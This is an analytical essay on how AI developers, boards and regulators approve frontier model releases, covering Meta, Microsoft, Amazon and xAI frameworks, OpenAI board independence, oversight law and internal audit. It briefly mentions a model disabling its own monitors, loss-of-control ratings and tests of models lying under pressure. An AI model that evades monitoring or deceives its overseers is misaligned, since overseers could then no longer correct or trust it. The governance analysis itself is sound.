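Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* rates a model's risk before safeguards as moderate or lower, high, or critical. The risk is high if releasing the model could "substantially contribute" to one of the catastrophes Meta has described, such as a small group of unskilled people making a biological weapon. Meta can release a high-risk model only after safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

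A model is critical if continuing to develop it could itself contribute substantially to a catastrophe, for example because the model might disable the systems that monitor it. A model is also critical if releasing it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe and Meta could not reduce the risk in the kind of release it had planned. In either case, Meta will continue development only after it finishes its risk assessments and shows that its safeguards reduce the risk to moderate.

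In the first version of Meta's framework, from February 2025, the measure for a critical model was headed "Stop development". In the second version it is headed "Develop with Mitigations". Meta would still have to halt development while it lacked adequate safeguards, so the practical difference may be small. But the new heading suggests that development normally continues, so a manager would find it easier to defend a decision to keep training a critical model.

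The word "uniquely" is also open to interpretation. If a rival's public model could help with the same attack, Meta's model might not uniquely enable it, and Meta could rate its model high instead of critical. Meta's framework requires it to protect critical models from theft, but only as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable".

Meta is more willing than OpenAI to publish numbers. In cybersecurity, testers give a model ten tries at simple hacking exercises, and one success in ten is enough. If the model's success rate on this measure is below 75% in every category, Meta rates it moderate or lower. This is stricter than it sounds, because a model with a 13% chance of solving an exercise on each independent try has about a 75% chance of solving it at least once in ten. A model that reaches 75% in any category is provisionally rated high, and Meta won't release it until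 it has taken harder tests. Meta might then give it a final rating of high if it breaks into a realistic company network, from start to finish, without setting off an alarm.

Meta also gives an example of how good its biology safeguards must be. On a set of dangerous questions, the model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when testers use a typical range of tricks. A model could therefore meet this criterion while giving unsafe answers to 60% of the questions asked with these tricks. Meta may require more when the risk is greater, and it does not rely on one test, but 40% is a low threshold for keeping people from getting help with a biological weapon. Because Meta gives a number, readers can challenge it, which they cannot do with OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize".

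The Chief AI Officer approves releases, supported by a Director of Alignment and Risk who works under them. One passage of the framework appears to let either of them approve a model, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. The same two people rate the model before safeguards are applied and judge whether the safeguards are good enough.

Meta's framework mentions directors only in a general sentence about overseeing product and regulatory compliance, and it does not require anyone to tell them about a critical rating. Meta is developing a way for employees to report breaches anonymously. Those reports will go to an internal compliance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, so the Chief AI Officer would be among those receiving a complaint that he or she had approved a dangerous model. At Anthropic, by contrast, a director must receive any report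 that concerns the officer in charge of the policy.

### Downloadable models and the Muse releases

Meta became known for models that anyone could download, but its framework also covers closed models, which run on machines Meta controls. Meta applies the same ratings to both. For a closed model, testers consider attackers who can only send it requests, but for a downloadable model they must also consider attackers who can retrain it. They train downloadable models on dangerous subjects themselves to see how capable the models could become.

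A model might therefore be acceptable in Meta's app but not as a download. If Meta later decides to publish the weights of a closed model, it has to update the model's report.

On April 8, Meta released Muse Spark, the first of its 2026 Muse models, and announced the new framework in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Meta concluded that layered safeguards had reduced catastrophic risks enough to release the model in its Meta AI assistant, a closed product. The full version of Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) is dated April 28, almost three weeks after the launch. The framework's only deadline for the report is "in a timely manner", so it would be hard to show that the report was late.

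According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), dated July 9, the next version reached high risk before safeguards in cybersecurity and in chemistry and biology, but moderate or lower risk for loss of control. Meta judged that with its safeguards, the risk was moderate or lower in all three areas, and released the model.

This is how the framework is meant to work, and the high rating is some evidence that staff can report an inconvenient result. But the conclusion applies only to the release that Meta planned. To publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.1, Meta would need safeguards that survive retraining, and attackers can usually remove safeguards quite cheaply. So Meta's own criteria come close to ruling out publishing the weights of a model rated high, unless researchers find safeguards that are much harder to remove.

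Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to accept weaker protection of a model's weights if it decides that the benefits of publishing them outweigh the risks. Its misuse rules still require the residual risk of a release to be acceptable, but the framework does not explain how staff should assess safeguards that downloaders can remove.

### Microsoft and the Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI once shared responsibility for approving OpenAI's most capable models. Their joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB) was supposed to review these models before either company released them.

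The DSB gave each company a chance to object to the other's plans, which is unusual among competing AI businesses. Microsoft had a reputation to protect, and its engineers knew enough to question OpenAI's tests. But Microsoft was also OpenAI's largest investor and wanted the models for Bing and its other products, so neither company was neutral. The DSB also depended on staff bringing models to it, and they did not do so before Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India.

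Each company later built its own procedure. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives the DSB no role in releases. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (which shares its name with OpenAI's document for regulators) leaves release decisions on Microsoft's models to the company's executives. It is unclear whether the DSB still meets or what it could block if it did.

Under Microsoft's framework, staff first quickly check whether a model may have any of three dangerous abilities: helping with weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, or completing complex tasks by itself, including AI research. If it might, they test it more thoroughly and rate the risk from low to critical. A model rated high or critical needs safeguards that reduce the risk to medium or low.

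Staff then have to persuade the executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, that the safeguards have reduced the risk enough, that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that Microsoft can release the model securely. Considering the benefits is sensible, since a model that helps nobody isn't worth even a small risk. But Microsoft receives some of those benefits, and its own executives decide whether they outweigh the risk.

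### Amazon and xAI

Amazon's framework sets critical thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. When a model crosses one, the testers must report it to the company's lawyers, the chief security officer and the senior vice president whose team built the model. Senior leaders then review the evidence on safeguards and make what Amazon calls a go/no-go decision.

The chief security officer is a useful addition because that person's main job is to prevent attacks rather than ship models. However, the framework does not give the officer a veto or specify what happens if the three recipients disagree.

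xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has the plainest release criteria of the five. Its August 2025 framework requires a model to answer fewer than one in 20 of a set of dangerous questions, and to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Anyone can understand these limits, but a model that lies 45% of the time would meet the second. The framework promises to assign "risk owners" to particular dangers and does not name anyone who must approve a release.

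Such criteria can miss problems like Grok's behavior on X, Musk's social network. On May 14, 2025, someone at xAI changed the standing instructions for Grok's account there without authorization, and Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI admitted that the change had bypassed its review process. It promised to stop employees from changing the instructions without review and to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

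In July, after another update, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI said the faulty code had been active for 16 hours and was separate from the underlying model. If so, no test of the model before its release would have found the problem. In both cases, a director with a veto over new models would have had nothing to vote on, because xAI changed how it used an existing one. An approval process also has to cover standing instructions and surrounding software, or employees can change a product's behavior overnight without anyone's consent.

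xAI released Grok 4, a new model, the day after the July posts began and published its model card in August, so Google was not the only developer to publish late.

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and SpaceX's directors are now responsible for Grok as well as rockets and satellites. Because Musk controls SpaceX, an independent director who wanted to delay a model against his wishes would have little leverage.

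### Why a conglomerate's board is further from a launch

OpenAI and Anthropic mainly build and sell AI models, so a major release is one of the most important things their directors could discuss in a given month. Alphabet also runs a search engine, a video site, an advertising business and a cloud service. Its board met eight times in 2025. The board could not review every major model, let alone every product that uses one, unless it delegated the work to a committee that could meet at short notice.

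In October 2025 Alphabet created a Risk and Compliance Committee, which would be the natural place for such a review. Its three members are independent directors who also sit on the Audit Committee, which oversees the accounts, and one of them chairs the pay committee. If Google had built Heron and found the flaw on a Friday, these directors would have had to learn about it, understand it and persuade their colleagues over a weekend, and Google's safety framework does not require anyone to contact them.

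A conglomerate like Alphabet, which earns most of its money from advertising, could easily survive a two-week delay to a model. The same delay would do much more harm to a company that depends on its latest model for revenue or for its next round of investment. Being careful may therefore cost Google less, although its managers also face pressure to keep up with competitors and may want the model for Search.

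The founders' voting power matters more in a serious dispute. *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, reports that founders hold 52.9% of the votes at Alphabet and 60.8% at Meta while owning less than 20% of either company's economic value. Their special shares carry ten votes each.

Seven of Alphabet's ten directors are independent, and the others are the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The seven could outvote the other three and delay a release. But if Page and Brin disagreed strongly enough, they could use their shares to replace those directors. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is both founder and chief executive, so the directors who might overrule him on a launch need his votes to keep their seats. At Anthropic, by contrast, the trustees elect most of the directors.

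Founder control could also protect a cautious decision. If Page and Brin wanted to hold back a profitable model for a year, other shareholders could not outvote them. But the decision would depend on what the two of them wanted. An independent director can advise them, but they have the votes to replace that director. Amazon and Microsoft have no founder with a majority of the votes, so their directors are freer in this respect, but their frameworks give directors no particular role in a release either.

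### What shareholders asked for

According to PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, a group of Alphabet shareholders asked the board in 2026 to rewrite the Audit Committee's charter so that the committee would formally oversee the responsible development and deployment of AI, including risks to human rights. The proposal did not ask for a power to approve or delay models.

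SHARE, a Canadian investor organization, argued that formal oversight would clarify who was accountable and bring problems to the board sooner. It cited a $68 million settlement over claims that Google Assistant had recorded private conversations, and the settlement of lawsuits alleging that chatbots had harmed minors. It also objected that the board had removed civil and human rights from the committee's duties in October 2025.

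The proposal got 3.7% of the vote. The founders could have defeated it by themselves, but it also had little support from other shareholders. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) reports that shareholders cast 12.95 billion of a possible 14.18 billion votes. If the founders cast all of theirs against the proposal, about 9% of the remaining votes supported it. By contrast, the same analysis estimates that without the ten-vote shares, support for giving every share one vote would have risen from 31% to 96%.

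So most outside investors were willing to challenge the founders' power but did not want this form of AI oversight. Glass Lewis suggests that investors hesitate to override a board unless somebody identifies a clear problem and a sensible solution, and that some may worry about overloading audit committees. Alphabet had also just created a separate risk committee, which made the Audit Committee an odd choice to oversee AI.

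| Proposal in 2026 | Company | Votes in favor |
|---|---|---|
| Make the Audit Committee formally responsible for AI oversight | Alphabet | 3.7% |
| Set up an AI advisory council focused on workers | Amazon | 0.001% |
| Report on the risks of using outside data improperly in AI | Alphabet | 12.3% |
| Report on the risks of using outside data improperly in AI | Meta | 10.2% |
| Give every share one vote | Alphabet | 31.2% |
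| Give every share one vote | Meta | 26.5% |

Average shareholder support for AI proposals of all kinds at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 7.6% in 2026. The topics changed from year to year, so the drop doesn't prove that investors care less about AI. But shareholders are putting little pressure on directors at these companies to get involved in releases.

### Chinese developers

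Leading Chinese developers publish much less about how they approve models. METR's list of twelve companies, which predates the 2026 revisions, includes some from South Korea and the United Arab Emirates but none from China. Zhipu, a Beijing developer, promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a safety framework but is not on the list. DeepSeek, Alibaba and others have signed a Chinese industry pledge to test their models for safety, but the pledge does not set release criteria like Google's or Meta's.

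The closest Chinese equivalent is a risk management framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, published with the consultancy Concordia AI in 2025. It sets thresholds for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. No leading Chinese company is known to give its directors a say in individual releases. Several of these companies publish their models' weights, and a board could not recall the weights after publication.

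## What makes a director independent, and can outside directors judge a model?

Outside directors can improve a release decision only if they are willing to disagree with the chief executive and know enough to do it well. The legal tests of independence address willingness by checking for jobs, payments and close relationships that might make a director reluctant to object. A person can pass all of these tests without understanding AI or having time to study a model.

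### How exchanges, courts and California define independence

On the New York Stock Exchange, an independent director must have no material relationship with the company, and the board decides which relationships are material. Some ties disqualify a director automatically, such as having worked for the company in the past three years, or having received more than $120,000 from it, apart from directors' fees, in any twelve months of that period. A director is also disqualified if he or she works for a firm whose business with the company, in any of those years, exceeded $1 million or 2% of the firm's revenue, whichever is greater. Nasdaq's rules are similar, but its limit on business dealings is generally 5% of the recipient's revenue.

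Because the New York rule's limit is a percentage of the customer's revenue, a big customer can spend a lot before its boss stops counting as an independent director. Robin Vince, who joined OpenAI's boards in July 2026, runs the American bank BNY, an OpenAI customer. BNY had revenue of more than $18 billion in 2024, so it could pay OpenAI over $350 million a year and Vince would still count as independent. The head of a start-up with revenue of $100 million would lose that status if the start-up paid OpenAI more than $2 million a year.

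The exchanges mainly care about independence from management, and the New York Stock Exchange does not disqualify a director just for owning a large stake. Both exchanges normally require a majority of independent directors, but they exempt a company if one person or organization holds more than half of the votes for directors. OpenAI filed confidentially to go public in June 2026, according to Inside Philanthropy (2026). Because the OpenAI Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, the company could probably claim this exemption once it lists. Its agreement with California would still require an independent majority.

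Delaware's courts apply no fixed limits. They ask whether a director could judge a particular decision on its merits, without owing too much to someone with a stake in it. Two cases involved ties that an exchange's numerical limits would not have covered. In 2003, a judge found that two Stanford professors were not independent enough to investigate fellow Oracle directors with close ties to Stanford, some of them as donors. In 2016, the state's Supreme Court doubted the independence of a director of the games company Zynga who owned an airplane with its controlling shareholder.

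In March 2025 Delaware's legislature made directors of listed companies harder to challenge in court. If the board finds that a director meets the exchange's independence test, courts now presume that the director is disinterested in any act or transaction to which he or she is not a party. A shareholder needs "substantial and particularized facts" to overcome that presumption. The change matters most for deals with insiders, and it won't cover OpenAI until the company lists.

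The California Attorney General's memorandum with OpenAI sounds stricter than the exchanges' rules. A majority of the company's directors must be neither employees nor managers, and must have "no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment", but the company's own board decides who meets this standard. The campaign Not For Private Gain worried in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the board would read the words too narrowly. The attorney general could presumably object to an absurd finding, but he would be challenging a judgment that his agreement left to the board.

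### Independent of whom?

Sam Altman, the chief executive, is the only OpenAI director who works in management, so the others pass the simplest test of independence. But tests based on jobs and payments can't detect loyalty or gratitude, and one of Altman's conditions for returning to OpenAI in 2023 was a board that "would work with me".

OpenAI's shareholders can remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation held 26% of the shares when OpenAI restructured, so removing a director over its opposition would have required the support of about 90% of the other shares. Investors cannot remove anyone from the Foundation's board, which includes the Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

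The Foundation is a large investor, though. Its interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, including $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). If a delayed launch cut OpenAI's value by 1%, the Foundation would lose about $1.4 billion on its existing shares, more than 30 times what it gave in grants that year. It also gets extra shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain fears that this arrangement favors speed and could bias the SSC. The directors don't personally receive the money, and they are allowed to consider only the mission when deciding on safety, but a director could sincerely believe that a richer charity is good for the mission.

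Directors who are also customers have mixed interests. David Vélez, who runs the Brazilian digital bank Nubank, another OpenAI customer, joined the boards with Vince (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Both banks presumably want better models soon, but they would also suffer if a model helped criminals break into banks. Their chief executives have run businesses in which separate risk teams and auditors are routine, and that experience could be useful to OpenAI, even if the customer relationship is awkward.

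Suppliers gain more directly from growth. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website that graded the company a year after the restructuring, alleges a pattern of self-dealing. It reports that Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Adam D'Angelo, who sits on the SSC, own shares in Cerebras, an AI chip maker that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum. Owning shares does not show that a director voted on his own deal, but it gives him a reason to favor anything that makes OpenAI buy more chips, such as a popular new model. By the time of the report card, the House Oversight Committee had opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general had asked securities regulators to scrutinize Altman's dealings.

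Independence from the AI industry as a whole is the hardest kind to combine with expertise, because most people who can assess a frontier model have worked for a developer, sold services to one or taken its research money. OpenAI describes Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, as a specialist in AI safety and in how reliably models behave under attack. He also co-founded Gray Swan AI, which tests the security of AI systems. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI until 2021, long enough ago that the job doesn't count against him under the New York rule. He also advises a US government center that tests models, and according to the OpenAI Foundation, he will recuse himself there from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. A rule that excluded everyone with such connections would probably leave the committee with nobody who could read a system card critically.

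### Counting OpenAI's independent directors

Not For Private Gain lists six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market: Altman, D'Angelo, Vélez, Vince, Bret Taylor, who is the chair, and Adebayo Ogunlesi. D'Angelo runs Quora, whose chatbot platform is a major OpenAI customer. Taylor's company, Sierra, builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers. The table applies that list to the boards after Christiano's appointment, assuming the SSC's earlier members have stayed.

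| Body | Voting members | Also on the company's board | With ties on the critics' list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company board | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Foundation board | 11 | 9 | 6 |
| Safety and Security Committee | 5 | 3 | 1 |

If only managers fail the test, eight of the company's nine directors are independent. If every tie on the critics' list counts, only three are, and OpenAI is two short of the independent majority it promised. Those three would also have to fill every seat on the company's audit, pay and nominating committees, which the memorandum reserves for independent directors. In October 2025 Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, said that four of the company's eight directors plausibly failed the test, so by the critics' measure the board has become less independent since the restructuring. At the time of that count, OpenAI's website described every director of the nonprofit except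 Altman as independent, but the company has not published the standard it uses.

The overlap between the boards is a separate problem. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organize the campaign, told Obsolete that it greatly weakens the Foundation's power to hire and fire the company's directors, because they would mostly be voting on themselves. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers must give people who sit on both boards annual training on their separate duties.

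OpenAI defends the overlap by arguing that the Foundation controls the business and that both have the same mission. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* calls this "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". Todor Markov, another former employee, thought the overlap mattered less because the nonprofit's directors owe a duty to the mission, which the attorneys general can enforce. Another, practical argument for overlap is that people who sit on the company's board hear about its products sooner, and in 2022 OpenAI's directors knew too little about them.

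The table lists far fewer ties for the SSC, which can halt a release, than for either board. The SSC's weakness is that only two of its five members serve just the Foundation, so to form a majority they need the vote of D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone or Nicole Seligman, who also sit on the company's board. Of the five, only D'Angelo is on the critics' list. Because the SSC's decisions are the ones that affect releases, the critics' case about customers seems weaker here than their case about overlap or their complaint that the committee has no staff.

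In 2025 Not For Private Gain argued that part-time directors could not oversee thousands of employees by themselves and needed full-time staff and consulting experts. By September 2026 it had found no public sign of either. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the nonprofit had made its first full-time hires only a few months earlier, and the hires it announced were mainly for grants and general operations. In the same trial, Taylor called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about safety research, so he may not have meant to deny the nonprofit's oversight role. Still, the description was odd, because the nonprofit has a committee that can halt releases.

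The Foundation has an unusually strong right to fix this. The company must give it the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. Employees lent by the company would still depend on it for their careers, so the Foundation would do better to hire its own experts, which it can afford. Ten experts at $1 million each would cost $10 million a year, at most 1% of what the Foundation planned in March 2026 to spend over the following year. It may already have made such hires without announcing them.

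### The duty to monitor

Delaware law requires directors to make a good-faith effort to hear about serious problems, though it does not require them to be experts. The duty takes its name from *Caremark*, a 1996 case about a health care company that paid around $250 million after prosecutors accused it of rewarding doctors for referring patients. Under the test later courts adopted, carelessness is not enough to breach the duty; directors must have made no effort to set up a reporting system, or have consciously ignored its warnings. The judge in *Caremark* called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

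Courts took the duty more seriously after *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). In 2015 a listeria outbreak caused by Blue Bell Creameries' ice cream killed three people. A shareholder sued the directors, and Delaware's Supreme Court let the case proceed. According to the complaint, the board had no committee on food safety, no regular time for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report problems. Managers had received warnings for years, but the board's minutes showed no sign that the directors heard them. Blue Bell pointed out that its managers ran a safety program and dealt with inspectors. The court replied that this did not show any effort by the board, and that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

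Boeing's board had many eminent outsiders, but it had similar gaps. Two of the company's 737 MAX airplanes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In 2021 a Delaware judge let shareholders sue the directors. The shareholders alleged that no committee was responsible for airplane safety, that the board did not discuss it regularly, and that employees' safety complaints had no way to reach the directors. They also alleged that after the first crash the board accepted management's assurances and treated the matter largely as a public relations problem. Boeing's insurers paid $237.5 million to settle, and Boeing agreed to add a director with safety experience and create an ombudsperson program for some employees. Both rulings came before a trial, so the judges assumed that the allegations were true.

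An AI developer whose directors never discussed dangerous abilities would closely resemble Blue Bell. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found oversight by a board-level risk committee at only three of twelve developers, and concluded that most chief executives kept substantial discretion over launches. It gave OpenAI 90% on this measure and Anthropic 25%. The scores reflect the developers' written commitments at the time. OpenAI's 90% was for its *Preparedness Framework*, which gives the SSC no power of approval.

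Directors can meet their duty to monitor without blocking a product. Suppose Heron, the imaginary model with a faulty biology safeguard, is due to launch on Tuesday. A board committee hears about the flaw the Friday before, questions the engineers for two hours and lets the launch go ahead. Those directors would almost certainly have met the *Caremark* standard, even if somebody later used the flaw in an attack. Their monitoring system brought the flaw to their attention, and courts would be reluctant to second-guess the decision they then made.

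The duty is also mainly about breaking the law. In 2009 a Delaware judge refused to apply it to Citigroup directors who had failed to foresee the bank's losses on mortgages, because taking risks is a normal part of business. A court could likewise refuse to apply it to a release that is dangerous but legal. These lawsuits recover money for the company, so somebody harmed by Heron could not use one to recover their own losses.

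A 2023 ruling about McDonald's may help directors more. It held that executives also have a duty of oversight, which includes reporting upward any serious warnings in their own area. But executives breach this duty only if they act in bad faith, so one who honestly thought Heron's flaw was minor would not be liable.

### What directors never hear

Imagine a developer has 100 serious safety problems over several years. Managers escalate 60 of them to the directors, who recognize 80% of those as serious. The directors therefore catch 48 problems (80% of 60). They never hear of 40 and misjudge the other 12.

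Even perfect directors would catch only 60, so appointing better experts cannot solve most of this problem. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) attributes the problem to how boards work. Directors are part-time and rely on executives for information, and executives may tell them what they want to hear. The unreported problems may also be worse than average, because managers have the most reason to keep quiet about a flaw that would delay a launch or embarrass them.

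Directors with no technical training can help judge a model if somebody explains the problem clearly. Heron's flaw lets an attacker past the safeguards one time in twenty. Such a director can ask how many tries an attacker gets. If the tries are independent, fourteen give the attacker a better than even chance of getting through at least once. A specialist like Kolter or Christiano would also ask whether the tries really are independent, whether monitoring would ban the user before the fourteenth, and what a successful answer contains. The director doesn't need to run the tests, but does need to know about the flaw and have a weekend to consider it.

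The next table shows how various reforms could change the numbers. The effects are invented too.

| Reform | Problems that reach directors | Share they recognize | Problems caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 80% | 48 |
| Dedicated staff help directors interpret reports | 60 | 95% | 57 |
| A separate risk function raises management's own reporting | 75 | 80% | 60 |
| Internal auditors find half of what managers leave out | 80 | 80% | 64 |
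| Employees report a quarter of what managers leave out | 70 | 80% | 56 |
| All four | 91 | 95% | 86 |

The last row assumes that auditors and employees find problems independently of each other. In practice they would often find the same ones, so the gain would be smaller.

More reporting can also make serious problems harder to recognize. If directors received 90 of the problems among a thousand trivial ones and recognized only 55%, they would catch about 50, hardly more than before. Schuett warns of "assurance fatigue", which can set in when several groups report to a board without coordinating.

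Directors prevent a bad release only if they act on the problem before launch. If they did so for only half of the 48 problems they caught, they would prevent 24 bad releases. Independence matters most at this step, because a director who depends on the launch may see the flaw and still vote to go ahead.

### Better sources for the board

Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, has proposed that AI developers adopt the Three Lines Model, which is common in banking. In the first line, research and product teams manage the risks of what they build. In the second, risk specialists help and challenge those teams. In the third, an internal audit team checks whether the first two lines are doing their jobs and reports directly to the board. Schuett made the general case for AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* and argued for internal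 audit in a later paper.

A separate risk function changes what managers report, because the person who decides whether a flaw is serious no longer has a launch date to meet. This works only if the risk function doesn't answer to executives who want the product released. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum both do, though they are better than letting a product team approve its own release.

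Internal auditors look for what managers left out. Schuett explains that a chief risk officer tells the board how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that report. The auditors could attend meetings, interview staff and check whether a developer follows its safety framework. An auditor with access to OpenAI's records could probably have found out in an afternoon how many of the disputed GPT-4 features the Deployment Safety Board had approved. Schuett finds it hard to say, though, what internal audit would have changed in the 2023 crisis as a whole.

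*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) discusses whether auditors could examine a model itself, the systems around it, such as monitoring and security, or the way the company makes decisions. Audits of a model give the most direct evidence of danger, but they are expensive and soon go out of date. Audits of decision-making are cheaper and last longer, and they may be the better start for directors who mainly want to know whether management is telling them everything. Auditors could sample test results and trace what management told the board about each.

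Audits are hard to schedule because new models come out so often. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate of one major model about every 110 days, so an annual audit would happen only about once every three releases. They suggest auditing different subjects on different schedules, including quick reviews when something changes. They also favor an in-house head of audit who brings in outside specialists, which lets the company limit who sees its most sensitive information. Giving auditors more access makes an audit more reliable but also increases the risk of a leak.

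Schuett concedes that auditors slow things down, and might have added weeks or months to the half-year that OpenAI spent on GPT-4 before its release. He also concedes that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors, and that few people know both auditing and AI. Delay is partly the purpose, since auditors who never delay anything are unlikely to be finding much. Managers' influence is the more serious problem, because auditors who give in to it would leave directors more confident but no better informed.

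When Schuett wrote, no frontier developer appeared to have an internal audit function. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have one, but Nasdaq does not. Internal audit teams traditionally concentrate on finance, so a developer could meet the New York rule without anyone auditing its safety tests.

Employees often know about a problem before any auditor does. Schuett suggests that internal audit could take their reports, since internal auditors do not answer to management but can still keep secrets inside the company. A direct line to a committee member would be simpler. Either channel works only if employees trust it, and that trust may be hard to build at OpenAI after it fired three safety researchers in October 2026. OpenAI's protocols for its embedded outside assessors cover discussions with employees, so the assessors might hear some concerns that directors do not.

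Giving directors dedicated staff is the cheapest of these reforms and the easiest for the SSC to adopt alone. The staff would mostly help directors understand the information they receive. But a staff member who had access to the company's offices and knew a few people on the testing team would also hear things that never reach a formal report, and this could matter more.

### Evidence from banks and hospitals

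There is little direct evidence that independent directors make products safer. Banking has been studied most, and the results suggest that independence is not enough. Erkens, Hung and Matos (2012) found that, among 296 financial firms in 30 countries, those with more independent boards had worse share returns during the 2007–2008 crisis. Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014) found that American banks whose independent directors had more financial expertise took more risk before the crisis. Those directors may have understood the risks and accepted them for the returns. Shareholders usually want a bank to take some risk, though, so a board that served them well could still have been bad for everyone else.

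The evidence for a separate risk function is better. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) scored American bank holding companies on how strong and independent their risk managers were. Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and less exposure to extreme losses during it. Careful banks may also hire stronger risk managers, so the managers may not account for the whole difference.

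Schuett cites studies that link internal audit to stronger financial controls, less fraud and better information security. These are also correlations, mostly from fields where auditors have decades of practice and agreed standards, whereas no such standards exist for auditing whether a model can help make a pathogen.

Hospitals may be the closest comparison, since their boards consist largely of part-time outsiders who oversee technical work that can kill people. Jha and Epstein (2010) surveyed the board chairs of a national sample of American hospitals. Fewer than half of the boards made quality of care one of their top two priorities, and boards of high-performing hospitals gave it much more attention than those of low-performing ones. Good hospitals might attract attentive directors, so this doesn't prove that attention saves patients. But it is a reason to ask how often a developer's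 directors discuss safety, as well as who employs them.

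## What do laws and outside assessors add to a company's own approval?

Laws in California, New York and the European Union require developers to write down their release criteria and can punish them for ignoring those criteria. None requires an official to approve a model before release, and only the European Commission can order a model off the market afterwards. Outside assessors have had more access to OpenAI since November 2026, but they have no vote on its releases.

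### What California, New York and the EU require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. Most of its duties fall on large frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million the year before. Each must write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company sets its capability thresholds, how it uses outside assessors, and how it reviews safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house.

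The law lets the company choose those criteria. A developer could set very high thresholds and promise only modest safeguards, and it would probably comply as long as it described them honestly and followed them.

By the time it releases a model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played. A good system card already does this. SB 53 doesn't require directors to review a release, but it does require large developers to give staff who work on serious risks an anonymous way to report problems, and to share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Quarterly reports are useful for a problem that builds up over months, but they would not help with a flaw found just before a launch.

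New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to replace most of the text with wording close to that of California's law, which removed the ban and reduced the fines. The final act, which applies from January 1, 2027, creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. It also gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days.

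The EU's AI Act is binding and covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses this risk. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way of complying with the act, and its Safety and Security chapter deals with the most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the Code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show another way that it complies with the act.

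The Code comes closest to a rule about release. A company that signs it must decide whether a model's risks are acceptable, allowing a margin for error, and must not go ahead until they are. METR's template for developers, based mainly on the Code, shows what this could involve: quick tests each time effective computing power doubles, a full assessment before release, and another at least every six months for the most capable model on the market. The Code also requires independent outside evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or the company has searched and found nobody qualified.

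| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act and Code of Practice (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who has the main duties** | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Much the same companies | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| **Due by release** | A public summary of risk assessments and outside testing | A similar public summary | A detailed report to the EU's AI Office; the public gets a summary where necessary |
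| **Boards and managers** | The framework describes internal governance; directors see staff reports every quarter | The framework describes internal governance | The company assigns oversight, ownership, monitoring and auditing of risk to specific people or bodies |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater |
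| **Can an authority block a release?** | No | No | The Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

The European penalties are much larger. For a company with revenue of $10 billion a year, 3% would be $300 million, or about 11 days' revenue, while $1 million is less than an hour's revenue. The Commission has been able to impose these fines only since August 2, 2026.

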